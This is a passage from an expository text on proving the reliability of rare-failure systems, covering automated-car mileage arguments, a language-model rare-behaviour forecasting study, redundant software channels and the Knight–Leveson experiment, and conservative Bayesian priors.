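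*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used this approach to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from near misses recorded by automated cars. The method assumes that crashes are more severe versions of the near misses in the data. According to *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), most such models include only near misses between vehicles and leave out curbs, barriers and lane edges, which feature in a large share of severe crashes where a vehicle leaves the road. Comparing the predictions with later crashes would test the assumption, but a very safe fleet would take a long time to have enough crashes, and the method was meant to avoid that wait.

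### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A company might test a language model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict what would happen at the larger scale. Even if a query produces a harmless answer in the test, it has some probability $p$ of producing a harmful one. Researchers can often calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for it to appear. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

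$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The method assumes that, among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a one-in-100,000 chance. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If it keeps falling by a sixth with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 100,000 queries will have about a one-in-3,000 chance.

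Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

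This is a more direct check than is possible in most traffic studies, but it covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and the line would still be fitted to ten points. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users may change their queries once they learn what works.

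### Hazards missing from the simulator

Suppose the simulator lacks a hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles on real roads and always kills someone. That hazard alone would give the car almost the same death rate as human drivers. Simulated driving would never reveal it, even with importance sampling, because the simulator cannot produce it. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles of real driving without encountering it, slightly more than the failure-free test for matching human drivers.

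The hazards that a simulator does include may also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated road users behave, how their vehicles move and how often different situations arise. In the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of everything around the car, so the tests could not produce crashes caused by the car failing to detect something.

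Zhao and colleagues suggest checking a simulator against a sample of real driving. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, and the simulator fails because the confidence is only 83%. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes. The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

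The narrow interval describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulation does not narrow that range. For rare failures, the check has almost no statistical power. If a car fails in one scenario in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no failures, and a simulator that leaves out the cause of those failures will match the road results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator also has to come from the quality of its physical models and development, which makes it a matter of prior confidence.

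Testers could apply importance sampling to real driving instead of a simulator by choosing difficult routes and giving each result a lower weight. To calculate the weights, they would have to know how often every relevant combination of road, traffic and weather occurs. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to shorten road tests. They found no study that had applied importance sampling to real driving, and concluded that no existing method could fully replace road testing.

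### What simulation can still do

Finding faults does not require an accurate failure rate. Liu and colleagues reported the roundabout fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it, and the fix was worth making no matter how often the fault would have occurred on real roads. With the method that found more varied crashes, Warner and colleagues spent about 50 cents of computing time per crash, so a developer can afford to repeat the search for every new version of the software.

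Simulation can also rank designs. In the truck test, a simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of runs with random errors, while the commercial software crashed in none of them. No plausible flaw in the simulator would reverse that order. Rankings are less reliable when designs perform similarly. If one design brakes earlier and the other sees better in fog, a simulator that doesn't model fog will rank the first higher.

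For a known hazard, simulation can support a bound that would be impractical to establish by driving. Suppose that, according to road logs, a car meets debris in its path once in 100,000 miles, and that the car gets through 30,000 simulated encounters with debris without a serious crash. The zero-failure formula then puts the chance of a serious crash at no more than one in 10,000 encounters, so debris causes at most one serious crash in a billion miles. Demonstrating that by driving alone would take three billion miles. The bound depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are, but engineers can compare them with real ones by putting debris on a test track.

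## Splitting the target between redundant channels

Engineers often meet a strict hardware target by adding spare parts, and the same arithmetic seems to offer a way round the testing problem. Suppose a safety system has two *channels*, each able to do the whole job alone, so that the system fails only if both do. If each channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 100 million. Demonstrating that directly at 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free demands, but testing each channel alone takes only about 37,000. (That is more than the usual 30,000 because 95% confidence in both channels at once requires 97.5% confidence in each.)

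Copies of one program fail together, so the channels have to differ. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs and passes on the majority answer. The saving in test time depends on whether the programs fail independently.

### Three versions and a vote

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, worked through a system that runs three versions once a second and takes a vote. Each version gives a wrong answer on one run in a million, so $p = 10^{-6}$. The vote fails if at least two versions are wrong on the same run. If they fail independently, the probability of this is

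$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

per run. Over the 3,600 runs in an hour it comes to $1.08 \times 10^{-8}$, or one failure in 93 million hours, which is well into the ultrareliable range.

Without independence, the same three versions could be far less reliable, though the vote never fails if no two of them fail on the same run. For the worst case, Butler and Finelli use as an upper limit the chance that any version fails, $3p$ per run, or about $10^{-2}$ per hour. The true maximum is half that, or about one failure every eight days, because a failed vote requires at least two wrong versions. Tests of the individual versions cannot distinguish the best case from the worst.

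The reason is clearer with just two channels, A and B. The probability that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \big[P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)\big]$$

Testing the channels separately measures only the first term. The bracketed term is the extra risk from shared causes, and it is not multiplied by a small factor. For the system to fail no more than once in 100 million demands, the joint failure probability must be that low, and someone has to show that it is.

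A tester could try to do this by collecting A's failures and checking how often B fails on the same demands. The table shows how long this takes if A fails once in 10,000 demands and the tester sees no joint failures.

| Share of A's failures on which B also fails | Both fail | Demands needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independence) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
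| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

To support the first row, the tester needs to observe 30,000 failures of A. That takes 300 million demands, which is the same test that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

A long test without joint failures can also mislead. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

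### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

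Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs. They compared each version's 241 results per input with those of a separate "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. If they had compared the 27 versions only with one another, they would have missed any failure common to all of them.

The versions were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

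Voting still helped a good deal. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Going by the published counts, a vote among three versions picked at random would fail on about 37, compared with about one if the versions failed independently. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but an assessor who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

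Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them occurred in two or more programs. For example, the specification required a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so common teaching does not explain them.

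### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics argued that the students had written the programs casually, without a strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

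Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method of the earlier UCLA experiments, and that their programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. The later UCLA study that supposedly disagreed had counted identical faults in six programs but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

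Some of the argument was about what counts as a failure. One critic, Mark Joseph, held that a vote fails completely only when a majority gives the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it produces no answer when one is needed. Each position suits some systems. Swedish railways used a pair of programs that safely turned the signals red if they disagreed, but an aircraft in flight often has no comparable safe state.

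The most useful evidence came from a NASA-led repetition with 20 versions, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its development method was close to the one the critics favoured, and one of them, John Kelly, took part. The study also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, and voting among three versions lowered the average failure probability from 0.006 to 0.0002. The critics' objection to using students was stronger, since all these experiments used them and professional teams might share more mistakes or fewer. The degree of dependence between versions of industrial software is therefore uncertain, but that is no reason to assume it is zero.

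### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never meet can still make the same mistake because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of all the programs that might have been written whose answer to input $x$ is wrong. The average of $\theta$ over the inputs met in use is the failure probability of a typical version. If a developer picks two versions at random, they both fail on input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs the probability is

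$$E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the result if the channels fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 1% of programs fail on each of those, and no program fails on the rest. A typical version then fails on one input in 10,000. Two versions fail together on one in a million, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.01% to 1%.

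Adding versions helps less than it would under independence because different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a spread of difficulty in which the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail and the average version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Under that assumption, a majority vote among five versions failed about 100 times less often than a single version, while independence would predict an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs took 17 versions, compared with five under independence. On inputs that cause more than half of all programs to fail, extra versions make the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's spread was a guess, since nobody had measured one for highly reliable software.

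Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed interest in generating many programs from one specification. In the difficulty model, having more programs allows a larger vote but doesn't make the hard inputs any easier. If all the programs come from one language model, or from several trained on much the same code, they may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

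The more promising approach is to make the channels different in kind. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties for two development methods, the probability of a joint failure is

$$P(A)\,P(B) + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

When the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. An assessor would still have to show that this holds for the particular system. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010), consider that essentially as difficult as assessing the whole system as a black box. They still consider diversity a good way to build reliable systems. Airbus flight-control systems, for example, had flown for a very large number of hours by 2012 with no apparent critical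 failure in the parts that used diversity.

### A second channel that may have no faults

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which an assessor can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the two channels fail independently. Channel A is a full-featured, complex program that will fail occasionally. Channel B does only the essential safety job and is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults. The idea came from the protection system at Sizewell B, where simple hard-wired equipment backs up about 100,000 lines of code.

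The assessor asks how likely channel B is to be *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. This is different from its probability of failure on demand. If one in 100 channels developed in this way has a dangerous fault, the probability of imperfection is 0.01, however rarely the fault causes a failure.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so their result is an upper bound:

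$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ is imperfect})$$

These two probabilities multiply because B's imperfection is the same on every demand, so A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about it. With two ordinary channels, A's failure would suggest that the demand was hard, and B would then be more likely to fail too.

Burns and Littlewood applied this to programs that must finish each task by a deadline. Engineers estimate channel A's running times by measurement, so A will occasionally miss a deadline. Channel B has simpler code, and engineers can calculate an upper limit on its running time by analysing the code and the processor mathematically. If the analysis is right, B never misses a deadline. The probability of imperfection has to allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong, for instance because the processor's manual contains an error.

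The multiplication assumes the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor has to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the system had to do, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone understood the requirements. If they did, A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they did not, A fails once in 100 demands and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the average values gives a system failure probability of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. The correct figure is the average of the products, $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is about eight times higher.

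Littlewood and Rushby handle such shared doubts with a separate probability $C$ that something common to both channels is wrong. They assume that the system then fails on every demand, which gives a bound of roughly

$$C + P_A P_B$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates for the two channels. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the result is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Better channels would not improve this much. If the assessor could justify $10^{-4}$ for each, their product would fall to $10^{-8}$, but the total would stay just above $10^{-5}$.

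The part that redundant channels share can be the equipment that connects them. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one in control had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as essentially a common-cause failure.

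An assessor can also add the doubts about A and B together, without modelling them or assuming they are independent. Someone who is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. But the claim may still have a 15% chance of being wrong, with no limit on how wrong, so it is much weaker than a failure probability of one in 100 million.

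The evidence for $P_B$ is also new and untested. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that thorough verification could support values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong. If B fails even once in its final testing, the claim no longer holds and the developers have to replace the whole channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore consider a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, which may fail, but with negligible probability.

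### Cameras, radar and lidar

Redundancy is especially attractive for automated cars because their sensors differ physically. One perception system can use cameras while another uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out mathematical rules for avoiding collisions. For example, a car must always be able to stop at least 50 cm from a pedestrian standing in a residential street. Following this rule does not protect a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect, so the researchers rely on redundancy for detection. They expect systems with different sensors to fail for different reasons, which would let developers test each system against a modest target and combine the results.

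Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much testing could be saved by splitting the target between redundant channels. They started from one death per 250 million kilometres on German roads, required automated cars to be ten times safer, and allowed perception errors to cause half of the remaining deaths. Perception errors may then cause at most one death per five billion kilometres, which takes 15 billion failure-free kilometres to demonstrate at 95% confidence. Labelling one image every ten metres over that distance would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent channels would need 261,000 kilometres each, and labelling would cost about 40 million euros.

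They then tested whether neural networks really do fail independently, using handwritten characters and small photographs. Even networks with different designs, training data and starting values had errors with a correlation of about 0.6. If two channels each fail with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both fail is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

For rare failures this is close to $\rho p$. With $p = 10^{-4}$ and a correlation of 0.6, the channels fail together about six times in 100,000, so the second channel works in only 40% of the cases where the first fails. For the joint failure probability to be at most twice its value under independence, the correlation could be no more than about 0.0001.

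Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks whose errors had an average correlation of zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving each network a different flat view of a three-dimensional digit, to represent different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively. The combined system still performed well below the level expected if the networks' errors were independent.

These were small academic tasks, and common errors on digits may be correlated quite differently from rare errors on roads. Real sensors also differ more than two views of a digit do. Fog that blinds a camera has much less effect on radar, so for some hazards the covariance could be negative. But both perception systems might learn from the same mislabelled examples, or the training data for both might contain no overturned lorries. The experiments do show that developers cannot assume two networks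 fail independently just because they were trained separately.

False alarms are also more dangerous in cars than in reactors. Either channel can shut a reactor down, and a false alarm mainly costs money. If either perception system can make a car brake, the car will brake for the false alarms of both, and sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Requiring both systems to agree would prevent most false alarms, but then the car could hit a pedestrian that only one system had missed.

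Developers can still get some credit for redundancy without assuming independence. Suppose the camera system misses a hazard once in 10,000 hours, and the radar and lidar system detects the hazard in all 300 such cases observed. The developer could then claim with 95% confidence that the second system fails in at most 1% of the first one's failures, or about one joint failure in a million hours. Collecting the 300 cases would take three million hours, or 75 million miles at 25 miles per hour, less than a third of what Waymo's fleet has driven. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise every camera failure, including those that the second system missed too.

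## Combining test results with earlier evidence and staged release

Before a car's road tests begin, its developers have usually verified some of its software, driven it in simulation and compared it with earlier models. They can combine this evidence with the test miles in a Bayesian calculation. Strong evidence can cut the test to a quarter of its usual length, but weak evidence can make it longer than usual.

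### How much a failure-free test can add

Suppose a car's death rate is either $\epsilon$ or a higher rate $p$, and a fleet of these cars drives $n$ miles without a death. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the rate is the lower one become

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{e^{-pn}} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

Let $p$ be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and $\epsilon$ a hundredth of that. A million miles without a death multiplies the odds that the true rate is $\epsilon$ rather than $p$ by 1.01. To reach 95% confidence in $\epsilon$ (odds of 19 to 1), an assessor must therefore start with 94.9%. A hundred million miles without a death roughly triples the odds, so the assessor can start with 87%, but most of the final confidence still comes from the prior.

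### Why a convenient prior is dangerous

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and statisticians often choose a distribution that is easy to work with and roughly fits what they believe. The choice hardly matters if the test produces many failures, because the data outweigh it, but it can decide the answer if there are none.

For example, suppose an assessor has good evidence for 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, and represents this with an exponential distribution, a standard choice for failure rates. The chance that the rate exceeds $\epsilon$ is then 0.1, but the chance that it exceeds $100\epsilon$, the human rate, is $0.1^{100}$. The assessor has unintentionally claimed to be almost certain that the car is safer than human drivers before it has driven a mile.

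### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad used for safety monitors, avoids this by requiring only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. The assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is at most $\epsilon$, the developers' design goal. The assessor also believes the rate cannot be below some tiny value, because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software.

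Of all the distributions that fit these beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim that the rate is at most $p$. After a failure-free test, a sceptic looking for that distribution would reason as follows:

- The probability $\theta$ should all sit at $\epsilon$ itself, because a better car would gain more credit from a clean record.
- The remaining $1-\theta$ should sit above $p$, because any rate between $\epsilon$ and $p$ would satisfy the claim.
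- It should sit only just above $p$, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test.

That leaves two possible rates, and the confidence in the claim after $n$ clean miles is

$$c = \frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

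For 95% confidence, $c/(1-c)$ is 19. If $\theta$ is 90%, $(1-\theta)/\theta$ is 1/9. The product is 19/9, and its natural logarithm is 0.747. Dividing that by $1.079 \times 10^{-8}$ gives 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the zero-failure formula.

| Prior confidence in a car 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no worse than them |
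|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior confidence of about 50% happens to give the same answer as the zero-failure formula. In the last row the assessor already has the required confidence, so no test driving is needed. The savings are more useful where the target is modest. For a farm vehicle with a design goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000, 90% prior confidence shortens the test from about 3,000 miles to 830.

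An assessor can use a prior with only two possible death rates without believing that the car must have one of them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that such a prior is a cautious reading of the evidence, consistent with the assessor's beliefs but not a description of them. If the assessor can justify more beliefs, fewer prior distributions fit them, and the result moves towards that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

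**No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the design goal.** The sceptic can always suggest that the true rate lies between the claim and the goal, and nothing in the stated beliefs rules this out. For a looser claim, the required mileage grows without limit as the claim approaches the goal, because $p-\epsilon$ is in the denominator. To claim a rate 10% above the goal, the assessor in the example needs 69 billion miles, compared with 25 billion under the zero-failure formula.

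This can become absurd, because an assessor whose only stated belief concerns a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands would still refuse to claim anything better after a billion demands without a failure. The assessor can avoid this by finding evidence for a further belief, such as modest confidence in a much lower rate.

**Different claims have different worst cases.** Suppose the assessor in the example has seen ten million clean miles and wants the car's average death rate, not the confidence in a bound. Very dangerous cars count for more in an average, so the sceptic would now choose a higher rate for the bad car, and the worst case is about 4.0 deaths per billion miles. Reusing the two rates above would give only 1.1. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for another question always gives an overly optimistic answer.

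### What one death does

If one person dies in $n$ miles, the probability of that record at death rate $x$ is proportional to $xe^{-xn}$. The sceptic now moves the probability $\theta$ from the design goal down to the floor, because a nearly perfect car would hardly ever have killed anyone. Writing $p_l$ for the floor, the required distance becomes approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{p}{p_l}\right)$$

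Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The classical formula requires 435 million miles after one death, so an assessor with strong prior confidence needs more miles than an assessor with none.

The result depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of one death in $10^{12}$ miles, the requirement is 920 million miles, and with one in $10^{10}$ it is about 500 million. A company that expects an occasional death should therefore work out in advance how often failures of tyres, brakes and other parts cause deaths, and use that rate to justify a higher floor. For a fleet with an extremely long record without a death, the further driving required after one death levels off at $1/\epsilon$, or 9.2 billion miles.

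When there are many deaths, the method becomes too cautious to be useful, and an assessor can simply estimate the rate from the deaths observed. In an example from Zhao and colleagues with 43 deaths, the method required 79 billion miles to support a bound of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles, while Bayesian inference with a uniform prior required 6.4 billion. To meet the method's requirement, the fleet's observed death rate would have to be 16 times lower than the bound.

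### Evidence from an earlier version or another city

Developers change their software often and send their cars to new places. Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise between restarting the mile count for each new version and pooling all the miles, in which the assessor states a confidence $\phi$ that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old one's. The same calculation works for a new city.

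The least favourable prior then has three possibilities. The table gives their probabilities when the assessor is 90% confident that the old version met its design goal.

| Possibility | If $\phi$ is 99% | If $\phi$ is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the design goal | 89% | 70% |
| Both are slightly too dangerous | 10% | 10% |
| The old version is nearly perfect and the new one slightly too dangerous | 1% | 20% |

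Failure-free miles with the old version are evidence against both versions being too dangerous, but not against the old version being nearly perfect and the new one being bad. After 69 million failure-free miles with the old version, the new one must still be driven about 19 million miles if assessors are 99% confident that it is no worse, or about 170 million if they are 80% confident.

The new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did because 90% confidence in the old version and 80% confidence in the comparison guarantee only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. Reaching 70% without the old record would take 194 million miles, so the record reduces the new version's requirement by only about a tenth. Driving the old version further would hardly help, since the new version would still need at least about 160 million miles. With 99% confidence in the comparison,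 however, about 93 million clean miles with the old version would be enough, and the new version would need no test miles of its own.

So it helps to collect evidence about the change itself. For a move to a new city, this could be data on weather, traffic and road layout. For a retrained network, whose behaviour may have changed anywhere, 99% confidence is hard to justify.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. Because dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They report that, under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios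 can replace about 120 summer ones as evidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000, and that further winter driving adds less and less.

Their figures look somewhat optimistic. After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, they report a worst-case confidence of about 90%. But their stated beliefs allow a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter and is slightly too dangerous in summer. Accounting for this lowers the confidence to 85% or less. The general point holds, because even on their figures it takes eight old scenarios to replace one new one.

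### Where a prior confidence of 90% could come from

One possible source is the developer's track record. Suppose a development method has been used on $n$ projects, and every product met its target. If each project succeeds independently with the same unknown probability $s$, and the assessor starts with equal weight on every value of $s$, the density after $n$ successes is $(n+1)s^n$. The probability that the next project succeeds is the average of $s$ over that density:

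$$\int_0^1 s\,(n+1)s^n\,ds = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Littlewood and Strigini used this rule to show how little a good record proves. Three successes in a row give an 80% probability that the next trial will succeed. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and reaching 99% takes 98.

They thought even these figures were probably too high, because the new project may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are, such as building an automatic landing system and building a fly-by-wire system. A failure-free test of the new product helps, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement.

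Butler and Finelli's objection to comparing design methods applies here too, because someone has to measure the earlier products' tiny failure rates to know that they succeeded. Showing with 95% confidence that one car model is 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. A company would need eight such records, or 220 billion miles, to justify 90% confidence in its ninth model, which is far more driving than a shorter test of that model could save.

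Evidence about how engineers built and checked the product has a similar weakness. Povyakalo and Strigini note that such evidence is often the only support for a claim that software will rarely fail, although current knowledge of software engineering does not justify using it this way. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work. Nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. If proofs had a good record, it could support a probability that a simple program has no dangerous faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use the operating experience of similar earlier systems to support such a probability in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*.

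For cars, Zhao and colleagues see the most promise in a simple safety monitor that does not use machine learning, which engineers could verify by conventional methods. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, are more doubtful about cars on public roads, because some dangerous situations are hard to detect and a monitor's effectiveness depends on the mistakes that particular car makes. They find the idea more plausible for a truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, where the surroundings are simple and frequent stops are acceptable.

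Another possible source of prior confidence is a falling rate of *disengagements*, when a human safety driver takes over from the software. This rate can overstate or understate the danger, because drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss real dangers. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and step in more slowly, which would lower the rate without making the car safer. Zhao and colleagues think a forecast from cleaned-up data might one day support a prior confidence, but only if similar forecasts made with 99% confidence have proved right about 99% of the time.

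In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby defends current aircraft certification by arguing that a prior confidence of a little over 90% that the software has no dangerous faults is enough, as long as the first prediction covers a limited amount of flying. With that confidence, a failure-free record supports a useful prediction for ten times as many hours of future flying. Certifying a whole fleet for 100 million hours would still take ten million hours of testing. But a new model enters service with only a few aircraft, and the first decision covers only about six months. If ten aircraft each fly 1,650 hours in those months, certifying them would take 1,650 hours of failure-free flight tests. The record from those six months then supports a prediction for the next six, when more aircraft are in service.

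This answers part of the objection, since 90% confidence that software is free of dangerous faults is easier to believe than a direct claim of one failure in a billion hours. But someone still has to justify the 90%. Even if that figure is correct, the worst-case chance of a catastrophic failure in the first six months is about 7%, far more than passengers would knowingly accept.

### The risk in early operation

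The 7% comes almost entirely from the possibility that the prior belief is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for the effect of such doubt. Suppose an assessor has confidence $P_L$ that the failure probability is at most $q_L$, and is sure that it is no higher than $q_H$ even if that claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

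$$P_L\,q_L + (1-P_L)\,q_H$$

With 99% confidence in one failure in a billion, and a worst case of one in 1,000, this is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Proving a lower $q_L$ would make no difference to the early risk. Strigini (2025) gives an airline example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, and the other 10% have one in 100, someone boarding a new model accepts a risk of about one in 1,000. His percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good data on how often accepted safety claims turn out to be wrong.

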